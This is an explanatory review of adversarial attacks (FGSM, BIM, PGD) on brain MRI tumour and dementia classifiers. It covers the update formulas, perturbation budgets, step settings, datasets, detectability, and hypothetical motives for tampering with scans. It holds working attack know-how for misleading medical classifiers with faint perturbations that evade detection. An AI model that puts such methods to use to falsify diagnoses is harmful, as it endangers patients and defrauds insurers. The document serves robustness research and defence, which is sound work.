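# Adversarial perturbations on brain MRI classifiers: how FGSM, BIM and PGD compare in harm, visibility and detection

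## Brain MRI classifiers and the perturbations that mislead them

A brain MRI classifier is a program that takes an MRI scan and returns a diagnosis, such as the type of a tumour. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the scan, designed to make the classifier give a wrong answer. Researchers who test these classifiers mostly use one of three algorithms to compute the change. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the image in a single step, while the basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) take many smaller steps. Researchers disagree about which is worst. Jaswal, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Resilience of CNN-Based Brain Tumor Classification Under FGSM, PGD, and BIM*, concluded that iterative methods such as BIM make attacks less noticeable and harder to defend against, but other researchers have found that software detects iterative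 attacks more easily. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what "noticeable" means, how large a change each attack could make, and which scans the classifier had to sort.

### From scan to diagnosis

Most of these classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which pass the same small filters over every part of an image and combine the local patterns into larger ones, layer by layer. The classifiers in these studies work on two-dimensional slices rather than the whole three-dimensional scan. In a typical preparation, Li and Oluwadare (2026, *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*) took one slice, rescaled its brightness to run from 0 to 1, shrank it to 224 by 224 pixels (50,176 brightness values) and copied it into three channels to suit networks first trained on colour photographs.

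A classifier's possible outputs depend on the labels in its training set. Deem, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *Brain Tumor Classifiers Under Attack*, trained networks to sort slices into three tumour types: glioma (in the brain's supporting cells), meningioma (in the membranes around the brain) and pituitary tumours (in the hormone gland at its base). Jaswal and colleagues included a fourth label, no tumour, and their network classified 97.92% of unaltered images correctly. Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021), in *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*, set a narrower task. Their classifier received a crop around a lesion that specialists had already marked, and its output was either cancer or no cancer. Najafi, Morsali and colleagues (2024), in *DFT-Based Adversarial Attack Detection in MRI Brain Imaging*, classified dementia using four labels, ranging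 from non-demented to moderate dementia.

The network gives each possible answer a probability, and the answer with the highest probability becomes the diagnosis. The loss is a number that grows as those probabilities move away from the correct label. Deem and colleagues used the common choice, cross-entropy, which for a single correct label comes down to

J(θ, x, y) = −log p(y | x)

where x is the image, y the correct label, θ the network's internal weights and p(y | x) the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If a glioma slice gets a 90% probability of glioma, the loss is about 0.11. At 10% it is about 2.30.

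Training adjusts θ to bring the loss down. An attacker leaves θ alone and adjusts x to push the loss up, using the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This gradient holds one number per pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter; a negative number means that darkening the pixel raises the loss. For a small change δ to the image,

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient at pixel i and δᵢ the change there. Each term in the sum is tiny. But an attacker who knows the gradient can choose the direction of every δᵢ so that all 50,176 terms add up, while in random noise of the same size most of them cancel. If every pixel carried equal weight, the chosen pattern would move the loss about 224 times as far as typical random noise (224 is the square root of 50,176). The figure is rough, since the approximation holds only for small changes, but it shows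 how an alteration that looks like nothing can overturn a diagnosis.

A classifier that fails an attack test is not necessarily unreliable on ordinary scans, because scanner noise does not follow the gradient. Joel and colleagues treat adversarial images as a stress test, and suggest that a network whose predictions can be flipped by tiny changes may also generalise poorly from one clinical setting to another. In *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning*, a policy article in *Science*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) describe the weakness as one that a carefully designed input exposes. They add that such a pattern has a near-zero probability of occurring by chance, so it shows that the network can be manipulated, not that it is inaccurate as such. Their reading is safer, since a link between attack results and performance at a new hospital would need its own evidence.

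### Budget, access and aim

An attacker free to repaint the scan could obtain any diagnosis, so studies set a limit. The budget, ε, is the largest change allowed to any one pixel:

‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The quantity on the left is the L∞ norm ("L-infinity"), the largest change to any pixel value in the image. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, multiplying ε by 255 converts it to the grey levels of an ordinary image file. A budget of 0.004 is about 1 level in 255, and 0.04 is about 10. Deem and colleagues tested budgets from 0.02 to 0.05, or roughly 5 to 13 levels, and Najafi and colleagues used 4/255 and 8/255, or 4 and 8 levels.

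The norm measures only the largest change to any pixel, so shifting one pixel by ten levels counts the same as shifting every pixel by ten. The change an attack actually makes, called the realised perturbation, can therefore be much smaller on average than the budget, and two attacks with the same ε can alter a scan by different amounts.

Budgets from different studies are not always on the same scale either. Joel and colleagues report large losses of accuracy at budgets of 0.002 and 0.004, but they had rescaled their pixels to unit variance. If ε applies to those rescaled values, 0.004 means four thousandths of a standard deviation of brightness. If an image's standard deviation were 50 grey levels, that would be a fifth of one level, which is finer than an 8-bit image file can store. It is therefore unsafe to treat their 0.004 as a tenth of Deem and colleagues' 0.04.

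The attacker's access matters as much as the budget. In a white-box attack the attacker has the target network and computes the gradient on it directly. In a black-box attack the attacker lacks that access, often computes the perturbation on a substitute network, and relies on it carrying over. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, measured the difference on three tasks outside the brain, using PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 0.02:

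| Images | Accuracy, unaltered | White-box PGD | Black-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | 91.0% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Chest X-rays | 94.9% | 0% | 15.1% |
| Skin photographs | 87.6% | 0% | 37.9% |

Their substitute network had the same architecture as the target, which gave even the black-box attacker an advantage. Deem and colleagues also tested attacks computed on one family of networks against another family, which is harder for the attacker and probably closer to what an outsider would face.

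Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct label and accepts any wrong answer. A targeted attack lowers the loss for one wrong answer chosen by the attacker. When the classifier has only two answers, as in the 2018 experiments or the cancer test of Joel and colleagues, the distinction disappears. With three or four answers, it matters clinically. A patient whose glioma is labelled a meningioma still sees a specialist, but one whose glioma is labelled "no tumour" may be sent home. Both count as one error when accuracy is calculated. The attack formulas in the papers by Deem, Joel and Najafi and their colleagues are all untargeted, so the reported accuracies do not show how easily an attacker could cause a chosen misdiagnosis.

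### Three meanings of "hard to detect"

"Hard to detect" can mean that a person cannot see the change to an image, that a detector (a program that tries to tell altered images from clean ones) does not flag it, or that a defence does not restore the right diagnosis. Adversarial training, for example, is a defence in which developers train the classifier on altered images with their correct labels.

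A perturbation's harm, visibility and detectability do not always go together. Finlayson and Kohane's team also pasted computed patches onto their images, and white-box patches cut accuracy below 1% on all three tasks. Sticker-like patches are often obvious to a viewer, according to *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, so an attack can be easy to see and still defeat the classifier. A change can also be too faint to see yet leave a regular trace in the image's frequencies, the fine and coarse ripples that add up to the picture. Najafi and colleagues built a detector to look for such traces and placed it ahead of the classifier, so that a flagged scan never reaches diagnosis. Adversarial training leaves the perturbation in place, but the hardened classifier may still get the scan right, even if the scan looks normal and passes every detector.

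Researchers treat these as distinct problems. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, a review for radiologists, sorts defences into those that rework the data, modify the model, or add a helper model to detect and neutralise altered images. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) treats detectability as a separate question from whether the attacks succeed. Jaswal and colleagues call iterative attacks both less noticeable and harder to defend against. These two claims need separate measurements, and neither measurement would show how often a detector flags the images.

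### The scans behind the results

Much of the tumour work relies on free public collections derived from the same dataset. Cheng (2015), in *brain tumor dataset*, released 3,064 contrast-enhanced slices showing the three tumour types. Li and Oluwadare count 1,426 glioma, 930 pituitary and 708 meningioma slices among them, from 233 recorded patients, or about 13 slices each. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, audited a larger Kaggle collection of 7,023 images in four classes. Its compiler merged Cheng's slices with two other sets, SARTAJ and Br35H. In notes reproduced in Chaki's *Brain Tumor MRI Dataset*, the compiler explains that the SARTAJ gliomas seemed to be mislabelled and were replaced with Cheng's, and that the "no tumour" images came from Br35H.

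A network trained on such a mixture can learn to recognise the source of an image instead of the disease. Vangala and colleagues gave a simple model only file properties, such as pixel dimensions, file size and compression settings. The model separated tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) of 0.959. An image classifier never receives the file size, as they point out, but traces of the source also survive in the pixels.

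They also found that 28.8% of the official test images had a near-identical copy in the training set, and that 95.5% of the test images they could trace came from a patient who also appeared in training. Removing the test images that had copies changed balanced accuracy by less than one point on average. Shared patients seem to matter more. When Li and Oluwadare trained four networks on Cheng's slices, balanced accuracy was 3.2 to 4.6 points higher if slices from one patient could appear in both the training and test sets than if each patient was kept to one set.

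For attack studies, this means the accuracy before the attack may be inflated. It is also unclear what a successful attack has disrupted, since a perturbation that flips "no tumour" to "glioma" may have affected a trace of the image's source rather than an anatomical feature. Deem and colleagues removed that particular shortcut by leaving out the no-tumour images. They used 4,023 public images of the three tumour types and reserved a tenth of them for attacks.

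Joel and colleagues instead used hospital data from a Yale registry of brain metastases, which are cancers that have spread to the brain. The registry supplied 4,000 lesions from 831 patients, labeled by pathology or clinician agreement, and the researchers balanced the cancer and non-cancer classes. The origin of these images is much clearer than that of the Kaggle mixture, but they come from a single institution, so the results may not carry over to other scanners.

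The dementia scans come from OASIS, the Open Access Series of Imaging Studies. OASIS's *Cross-sectional MRI Data in Young, Middle Aged, Nondemented and Demented Older Adults* covers 416 people aged 18 to 96, of whom 100 had a diagnosis of very mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease. Najafi and colleagues used a Kaggle version with 86,437 images: 67,222 non-demented, 13,725 very mild, 5,002 mild and 488 moderate. A program that always answered "non-demented" would be right on 78% of them, so the researchers resampled the classes before training. If the Kaggle version draws on that OASIS release, it holds around 200 images per person, and therefore far fewer independent cases than images.

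### Who would alter a scan, and whether anyone has

In 2018 Finlayson, Kohane and their co-authors argued that people have a financial motive to attack medical classifiers. They imagined an insurer that pays for skin surgery only after a program confirms the need for it, and a dermatologist who alters the photographs to get the confirmation. An insurer might alter mildly positive eye images so that fewer patients qualify for treatment. A drug company could adjust the scans from which a program measures tumours in a clinical trial. Swapping in another patient's image would be riskier than perturbing the original, which still matches the patient. Medical images are often as individual as fingerprints, and a system could check new ones against earlier ones.

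The *Science* article the following year included an example less motivated by money, in which a doctor words a record so that an algorithm will approve a painkiller the patient badly needs. None of these scenarios involves brain MRI. The imaging scenarios work only if an algorithm's answer decides a payment or an approval and the attacker can tamper with the image before the algorithm receives it.

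These attacks were all hypothetical. In March 2019 Finlayson and colleagues wrote in *Science* that sophisticated adversarial attacks "have yet to be found in the health care context", though they described cruder gaming of billing codes as rampant. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), the Harvard institute where two of them worked, wrote that adversarial examples in general had yet to make a significant impact outside research. Five years later Najafi and colleagues still described altered insurance claims and forensic reports as possibilities. The brain MRI experiments are laboratory tests in which researchers attack networks they have trained.

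The lack of a known case is weak reassurance, because hospital staff are unlikely to notice a change of a few grey levels. The *Science* paper proposed that hospitals extract and store a digital fingerprint of each image at capture, so that investigators could later check whether anyone had changed the file.

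## How FGSM, BIM and PGD compute a perturbation

An attacker with a scan x, its correct label y and access to the network's gradients has an optimisation problem to solve:

maximise J(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

FGSM, BIM and PGD try to increase the classifier's loss as much as possible without changing any pixel by more than a set budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats FGSM and its iterative variants as different attempts to solve this problem. FGSM estimates the perturbation from a single gradient, while BIM and PGD compute a new gradient after every step and adjust the perturbation accordingly.

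FGSM and the standard forms of BIM and PGD do not search for the smallest change that would flip the diagnosis. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find minimal perturbations. If a change of two grey levels would flip the diagnosis and the budget is eight, the attack still pushes the change towards eight.

### FGSM: one full-sized step

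Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced FGSM. Its rule is

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x_adv is the altered scan and ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, the list of numbers gᵢ from the previous section. The sign function replaces each number with +1, −1 or 0. Each pixel therefore gets brighter or darker by ε, whichever raises the loss, or stays the same if its gradient is zero.

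FGSM's rule follows from treating the loss as linear, so that a small change δ alters it by approximately Σ gᵢδᵢ. Each pixel has its own limit, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ), which makes it ε|gᵢ|. The predicted rise in the loss is therefore ε Σ|gᵢ|, the largest for any change within the budget.

The simplification does not weaken the attack on logistic regression, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into the probability of one of two labels. The sign of every gᵢ depends only on the weights and the correct label, so FGSM finds the most damaging change the budget allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because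 they too behave almost linearly. Designers favour near-linear components because these make networks easier to train.

The sign function discards the size of each gᵢ, so a pixel with a hundredth of another's influence changes by the same amount. On an MRI slice, FGSM therefore alters regions with little bearing on the diagnosis as much as it alters the tumour.

### BIM: small steps from the clean scan

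Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, turned FGSM into an iteration. BIM starts from the clean scan, x₀ = x, and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)))

where xₜ is the image after t steps and α is the step size. The important difference from FGSM is that BIM computes the gradient at xₜ, the current image, and not just once at x.

The clip function removes any excess. If a pixel has the value p in the clean scan and the step proposes a new value q, then on a brightness scale from 0 to 1

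clip(q) = min{1, p + ε, max{0, p − ε, q}}

With p = 0.50 and ε = 0.03, a proposed value of 0.54 becomes 0.53. The 0 and the 1 in the formula keep the result within the valid brightness range. These limits matter for MRI because much of a slice can be black background. A pixel at exactly 0 can get brighter but not darker, so the attack may be unable to change it.

Kurakin and colleagues worked in grey levels from 0 to 255 and set α to one level. They used the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε as the number of steps, which gives 5 steps for a budget of 4 levels, 10 for 8 and 20 for 16. They chose this rule of thumb to let pixels reach the edge of the budget while keeping the amount of computation manageable. At these budgets, the steps add up to 1.25ε, a quarter more than a pixel needs to move from its clean value to the limit.

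Both rules move the scan away from its correct label. To aim for a particular wrong label, the attacker replaces y with that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Kurakin and his co-authors did this with the label the network had given the lowest probability. The minus sign often causes confusion because *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* presents the targeted form, with a subtraction, simply as FGSM.

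### PGD: the same steps from a random start

Mądry and colleagues used PGD both to attack networks and to train resistant ones. PGD begins at

x₀ = x + r

where each rᵢ is a random number between −ε and ε. It then repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)))

The symbol Π stands for projection, which replaces the proposed image with the nearest image inside the budget. Despite the word "descent" in its name, projected gradient descent (PGD) climbs the loss, because it descends on the negative of the loss.

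Under a per-pixel limit, this projection is the same operation as BIM's clipping. Call the proposed image q. The nearest permitted image is the z that minimises

Σ(zᵢ − qᵢ)², subject to |zᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Each term of the sum and each limit involves only one pixel, so every zᵢ can be chosen separately. If qᵢ is within ε of the clean value xᵢ, the best choice is zᵢ = qᵢ. Otherwise, it is the nearer end of the permitted range, xᵢ + ε or xᵢ − ε. Clipping makes this choice for every pixel. Requiring valid brightness values only shortens the permitted range for some pixels, so the argument still holds.

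Some studies limit the overall length of the perturbation, √(Σδᵢ²), instead of the change to each pixel. Projection then shrinks all the pixel changes by a common factor. For a proposed change of (3, 4) and a limit of 1, projection gives (0.6, 0.8), while clipping each pixel gives (1, 1), which still exceeds the length limit. Foolbox, a software library of attacks, has a separate version of PGD for length limits. Brain MRI studies that compare FGSM, BIM and PGD normally use the per-pixel limit.

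BIM and PGD produce the same image if they have the same starting point, step size and number of steps. Mądry and his co-authors acknowledged this, writing that multi-step FGSM is "essentially projected gradient descent". Attack libraries also implement the two as one algorithm. CleverHans uses the same code for both, running BIM when the random start is off and Mądry's method when it is on. Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks* lists the basic iterative method as an alias for an iterative projected-gradient attack.

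PGD's random start is useful because the loss can have several local maxima, which are images from which no small permitted change raises the loss any further. Different starts can lead to different maxima, so an attacker can run PGD several times and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues tested how much the start matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starts for each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, but the final images were about as far apart as random points within the budget, so many different perturbations did roughly equal harm. The test used handwritten digits and small colour photographs, so the result applies to MRI only by analogy.

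In *Exploring adversarial attacks in federated learning for medical imaging*, Darzi, Dubost and colleagues (2023) attacked networks trained on brain tumour MRI and on images of lymph node tissue using federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared network without exchanging their scans. The researchers identified the random start as the practical difference between PGD and BIM, and found that the two gave the same or negligibly different results with equal numbers of iterations, as the mathematics would suggest. If another study reports a large gap between attacks labelled BIM and PGD, the step settings are the first thing to check.

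### When all three attacks reach the same image

If the gradient g is constant throughout the budget ε, all three attacks return the same image, x + ε · sign(g), given enough steps. FGSM moves every pixel to its limit in one step. BIM moves each pixel in the same direction at every step, so with step size α and T steps, the pixel reaches its limit once αT ≥ ε, and clipping then keeps it there. PGD can need more steps because its random start may put a pixel at −ε when the gradient moves it toward +ε. It is certain to reach the limit only if αT ≥ 2ε.

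The three attacks can therefore differ only if an iterative attack runs out of steps or the gradient changes sign somewhere within the perturbation budget. A sign change requires the loss to be curved, so that the best direction for one pixel depends on how far the others have already moved.

Mądry and colleagues observed that at small budgets the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find images similar to PGD's. The two methods may agree less on medical images. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* plotted the loss around retinal, chest and skin images and found it far sharper than around ordinary photographs. The paper suggests this is because networks designed for large photograph collections are needlessly complex for simple medical tasks.

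That finding is suggestive but not conclusive. A sharp loss climbs steeply, but if the slope were perfectly straight, all three attacks would still end at the same point. Their results differ depending on how often the slope changes direction, which one would have to measure for a given MRI network by counting sign changes along an attack's path.

### A worked example with two pixels

Two pixels are enough to show how curvature separates the attacks. Let u and v be the changes to the pixels in units of ε, so that each can run from −1 to 1. Let J be the change in the loss relative to the clean scan:

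J = u + 0.45v − 2uv

Brightening the first pixel alone raises the loss, and so does brightening the second alone. Brightening both brings in the last term, which lowers it. A network that responds to the contrast between neighbouring pixels might behave a little like this. The gradient has two components:

∂J/∂u = 1 − 2v and ∂J/∂v = 0.45 − 2u

At the clean scan, (0, 0), the gradient's components are 1 and 0.45. Both are positive, so FGSM brightens both pixels by the maximum amount, to (1, 1). Under the flat-slope approximation, the loss would rise by 1.45. It actually changes by 1 + 0.45 − 2 = −0.55, so the attack has lowered the loss and made the correct label more probable.

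BIM with ten steps of 0.1 starts in the same direction and reaches (0.3, 0.3) after three steps. At that point ∂J/∂v is 0.45 − 0.6 = −0.15, so BIM starts decreasing the second pixel while it keeps increasing the first. After the remaining seven steps it is at (1, −0.4), where J = 1.62.

PGD here uses steps of 0.25 and also starts from the clean scan, so only the step size differs. The first step leads to (0.25, 0.25), where ∂J/∂v is already slightly negative. The path continues through (0.5, 0) and (0.75, −0.25) to (1, −0.5). Clipping then holds the first pixel at 1 while the second keeps decreasing, and the sixth step reaches (1, −1). J is 2.55 there, the highest value within the budget. Further steps do not change the image.

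The table also gives the root-mean-square (RMS) change, the square root of the average squared pixel change, as a simple measure of the perturbation's actual size. It includes BIM with Kurakin and colleagues' original settings for a budget of 8 grey levels.

| Attack | Step size | Steps | End point (u, v) | Change in loss | RMS change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | −0.55 | 1 |
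| BIM | 0.1 | 10 | (1, −0.4) | 1.62 | 0.76 |
| BIM, original settings | 0.125 | 10 | (1, −0.75) | 2.16 | 0.88 |
| PGD from the clean scan | 0.25 | 10 | (1, −1) | 2.55 | 1 |

BIM with steps of 0.1 changes the scan less than FGSM does and raises the loss more. The smaller change comes from BIM's settings rather than from iteration itself, since PGD is also iterative and changes the scan as much as FGSM does. Ten steps of 0.1 are just enough to move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the budget. The second pixel moved up for three steps, so the remaining seven could not bring it down to −1. With sixteen steps, BIM would also have reached (1, −1).

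A random start can also lead PGD to the corner (−1, 1), a second local maximum with J = 1.45. If the steps are very small and there are enough of them, about 37% of random starting points lead there and the rest lead to the higher maximum at (1, −1). A single run of PGD from a random start can therefore do worse than a run from the clean scan, which is why careful testers restart it. The chance that five random starts all miss the higher maximum is less than 1%.

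Judging by the gradient at the clean scan, the corner (−1, 1) should lower the loss by 0.55, but it raises the loss instead. Mądry and colleagues found perturbations like this in real networks.

The example exaggerates in two ways. On a real scan with tens of thousands of pixels, FGSM usually raises the loss even if many pixels end up on the wrong side. The two maxima here also differ considerably in height, whereas those in Mądry's experiments were nearly equal. The same mechanism can still leave budget unused on a real scan, because it depends only on the step settings and on pixels changing direction.

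### How step settings leave budget unused

The effect is easy to quantify. Suppose an attack starts from the clean scan and its steps add up to exactly the budget, αT = ε. If k of the T steps move a pixel one way and the others move it the opposite way, the pixel ends at a distance of

ε · |1 − 2k/T|

from its clean value. In the example, three steps out of ten went up and seven went down, which gives 0.4ε. Even one contrary step in ten reduces the change to 0.8ε. An attack with distance to spare can make up for early detours.

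The table below gives the settings used in several studies, with the total distance a pixel's value could move (steps multiplied by step size). It includes two sets of test settings from Mądry and colleagues, one for digits and one for photographs.

| Source | Attack | Steps | Step size | Total distance | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, budget of 8 levels | BIM | 10 | ε/8 | 1.25ε | no |
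| Joel and colleagues | BIM | 10 | ε/10 | 1ε | no |
| Joel and colleagues | PGD | 10 | ε/4 | 2.5ε | no |
| *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* | BIM | 40 | ε/40 | 1ε | no |
| *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* | PGD | 20 | ε/10 | 2ε | yes |
| Deem and colleagues | PGD | 10 | ε/10 | 1ε | yes |
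| Deem and colleagues | PGD | 20 | ε/20 | 1ε | yes |
| Deem and colleagues | PGD | 20 | ε/4 | 5ε | yes |
| Mądry and colleagues, digits | PGD | 40 | ε/30 | 1.33ε | yes |
| Mądry and colleagues, photographs | PGD | 20 | ε/4 | 5ε | yes |

In both medical studies that ran BIM and PGD side by side, BIM's steps added up to exactly 1ε and PGD's to at least 2ε. Joel and her co-authors started both attacks from the clean scan and gave both ten steps, so any gap between their BIM and PGD results reflects only the step size. Their comparison doesn't test the random start, the one feature that distinguishes the algorithms. The comparison on retinal, chest and skin images is harder to interpret because step size, number of steps and starting point all differed between the attacks.

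A random start combined with a short total distance also leaves part of the budget unused, even if the loss is perfectly flat. For example, a pixel that should move to +ε but starts at −0.6ε gets no further than +0.4ε if its total distance is 1ε. Half of all pixels start on the wrong side of their clean value and fall short like this. Averaged over all starting points, the RMS change is √(2/3) of the budget, or about 0.82ε.

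Two of the three PGD settings used by Deem and colleagues are of this type. They ran PGD with ε = 0.03, about 7.7 grey levels. On a flat loss, those two settings would have produced an RMS change of roughly 6.2 levels, while FGSM with the same ε would have produced the full 7.7 (ignoring pixels already at the ends of the brightness scale). In attacks between networks, the third setting produced the largest losses of accuracy, which Deem and colleagues attributed to its larger step combined with more iterations. Based on the figures above, a simpler description may be that only the third setting let every pixel move far enough to reach its limit.

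Software options can also shrink the actual perturbation. Foolbox's documentation describes one option that stops an iterative attack as soon as the classifier gives a wrong answer, and another that searches automatically over values of ε, using the user's value only as a starting point. If a study used either option, readers could not tell from its stated budget how much it changed its scans. Foolbox's standard PGD settings are 40 steps of ε/30 with a random start, the same proportions that Mądry and colleagues used for digits. On a flat loss, these settings would leave about a third of the pixels short of the limit.

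To interpret a comparison of attacks, a reader needs to know the step size, the number of steps and the starting point as well as ε. A measurement of the actual perturbation is better still, because the settings only show how large it could have been.

### One name, several definitions

The names do not reliably convey these details because authors define BIM and PGD in conflicting ways. The clearest case is Joel and colleagues, whose main text gives BIM the formula with clipping and PGD the formula with projection, while their supplement swaps the two. Clipping and projection are the same operation here, so the swap does not affect the images, and the formulas do little to distinguish the attacks. The study is also inconsistent about the random start, using one random initialisation for PGD in adversarial training but starting from the clean scan in testing.

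Najafi and colleagues distinguish BIM from PGD by when each attack stops. They say BIM ends once the total perturbation exceeds ε, and PGD continues until the size of the perturbation reaches a specified threshold. There seems to be no real difference between these rules, and neither is part of the original algorithms, which run for a set number of steps. Adding such a rule would affect the result, because if "size" means the largest change to any pixel, the attack ends when the first pixel reaches its limit. In the two-pixel example, PGD would stop after four steps at (1, −0.5), with J at about 1.78 instead of 2.55.

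Other discrepancies are probably misprints. The PGD formula of Mądry and colleagues takes the gradient at the clean image x instead of the current image xₜ. An attack that followed this formula would move in the same direction at every step and, given enough steps, end at the FGSM image. That can't be what they ran, since PGD reduced the accuracy of their networks more than FGSM did. Najafi and colleagues print the gradient the same way for both BIM and PGD. The formula in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* clips each step instead of the total change. Steps smaller than ε would never be clipped, so the total change would have no limit.

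*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* gives a formula for BIM without clipping. With that study's settings, the perturbation still stays within the limit ε, because 40 steps of ε/40 cannot add up to more than ε. Larger steps could exceed the limit.

*One Noise to Rule Them All* (2024) has the most consequential variant, a BIM formula that uses ε as the step size. In the two-pixel example, the first step goes to (1, 1), as in FGSM. Both gradient components are negative there, so the second step returns to (0, 0), the clean scan. BIM would keep alternating between these two points and return the original scan after any even number of steps.

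In a robustness study, the labels BIM and PGD are therefore weak evidence of what the researchers did. The attacks called "PGD" in two studies may differ more from each other than BIM and PGD do within one study.

### What each attack costs

Most of the computation in each attack goes into the gradient, which takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. FGSM computes one gradient per scan, BIM computes one per step, and PGD computes one per step for every restart.

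| Attack | Gradients per scan | Typical figures |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 |
| BIM | T | 10 to 40 |
| PGD | T × number of starts | 10 to 40 for one start |

With equal numbers of steps, one run of PGD takes about as much computation as BIM, since choosing a random starting point adds almost none. Joel and colleagues used ten gradients for each. On retinal, chest and skin images, the 40-step BIM took twice as much computation as the 20-step PGD but could move only half as far in total, so more computation does not guarantee a stronger attack.

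Testing a classifier with these attacks takes little computation, so speed is a poor reason to use FGSM alone. On the roughly 400 scans that Deem and colleagues reserved for attacks, FGSM takes about 400 gradient computations per network, and 20-step PGD takes about 8,000.

Using many restarts takes far more computation. The most thorough test that Mądry and colleagues ran on digits combined 100 steps with 20 restarts, or 2,000 gradients per image. A network trained to resist attacks was 93.2% accurate against a single run of 40 steps and 89.3% accurate against this test, which took fifty times the computation.

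The amount of computation matters most in adversarial training, where developers have to compute new perturbations throughout training. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps per image on photographs. Each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training update, so training takes roughly eight times the usual computation, compared with about twice for FGSM. Joel and colleagues also used up to seven steps but attacked only half of the images in each batch, which reduces the total to about four and a half times the usual computation.

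## Three views on which attack is hardest to notice

Researchers hold three views on which attack is hardest to notice. Some say iterative attacks are, because many small steps produce fainter changes than one large step does. Others hold nearly the opposite view, that the better an attack works, the more it disturbs the features inside the classifier and the easier it is for a detector to catch. A third view is that the choice of attack matters less than its budget, its step size, when it stops and which detector it faces.

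### Iterative attacks make finer changes

Kurakin and colleagues made the original case for iterative attacks in the paper that introduced BIM. They attacked Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, using 50,000 images and budgets from 2 to 128 grey levels. FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest budgets, but accuracy then stayed about the same up to a budget of 32. It fell almost to zero only at 128, where the noise made the pictures unrecognisable to people too. At budgets below 48, BIM caused more misclassifications than FGSM did, using "much finer perturbations" that left the pictures intact. With FGSM a larger budget always means more noise, while an iterative attack can undo a change that no longer helps.

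The step settings probably explain part of this fineness. Kurakin and colleagues' rule for the number of steps gave BIM few extra steps at large budgets. With a budget of 128 levels, BIM took 132 steps of one level each, only four (3%) more than a pixel needs to reach its limit, so any pixel that took more than two steps in the wrong direction ended up short.

An attack can be fainter still if it stops as soon as it succeeds. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, ran BIM this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. The average length of the perturbation was 0.48, compared with 2.74 for FGSM. Spread evenly over the image, that is about 2 grey levels per pixel instead of 13. This is better evidence than faintness alone because BIM also did more harm, leaving 0.57% of the images correctly classified, compared with 7.03%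 for FGSM.

Some detectors also do worse against iterative attacks. Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, measured how sharply brightness changes from pixel to pixel. At a budget of 16/255, the FGSM images differed from the clean image by a factor of 4.1 to 5.0, and the PGD images by a factor of only 1.9 to 2.2. Corbino tested a single photograph of peppers, so the result shows how the perturbations can differ but doesn't provide a detection rate.

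Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) made a broader comparison in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*. They trained small networks to spot altered CIFAR-10 images, then plotted each attack's detectability against the classifier's accuracy under that attack. This allows a comparison of attacks that do equal harm, and on that basis they ranked FGSM as a weak attack and BIM as a stronger one. Detectors trained on BIM images also caught FGSM images, but not the other way round.

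However, fine changes are easily destroyed. When Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images and photographed the prints, this undid iterative perturbations more often than FGSM's. A defence that reprocesses every image might therefore work better against iterative attacks, whose changes are fainter.

### The brain tumour experiment

Jaswal and colleagues, writing in *IEEE Access*, applied the argument to brain MRI. Their four-class network produced these results:

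| Scans | Accuracy | Percentage points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.92% | – |
| FGSM | 67.62% | 30.30 |
| PGD | 77.48% | 20.44 |
| BIM | 79.71% | 18.21 |

FGSM did by far the most harm, which reverses the order in the photograph experiments. Jaswal and colleagues also computed the RMS change, which they call RMSE, and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic version of the same measure that rises as the change gets fainter. They concluded that iterative methods such as BIM make attacks less noticeable and harder to defend against. The abstract doesn't give the RMSE or PSNR values, the budget, the step size or the number of steps.

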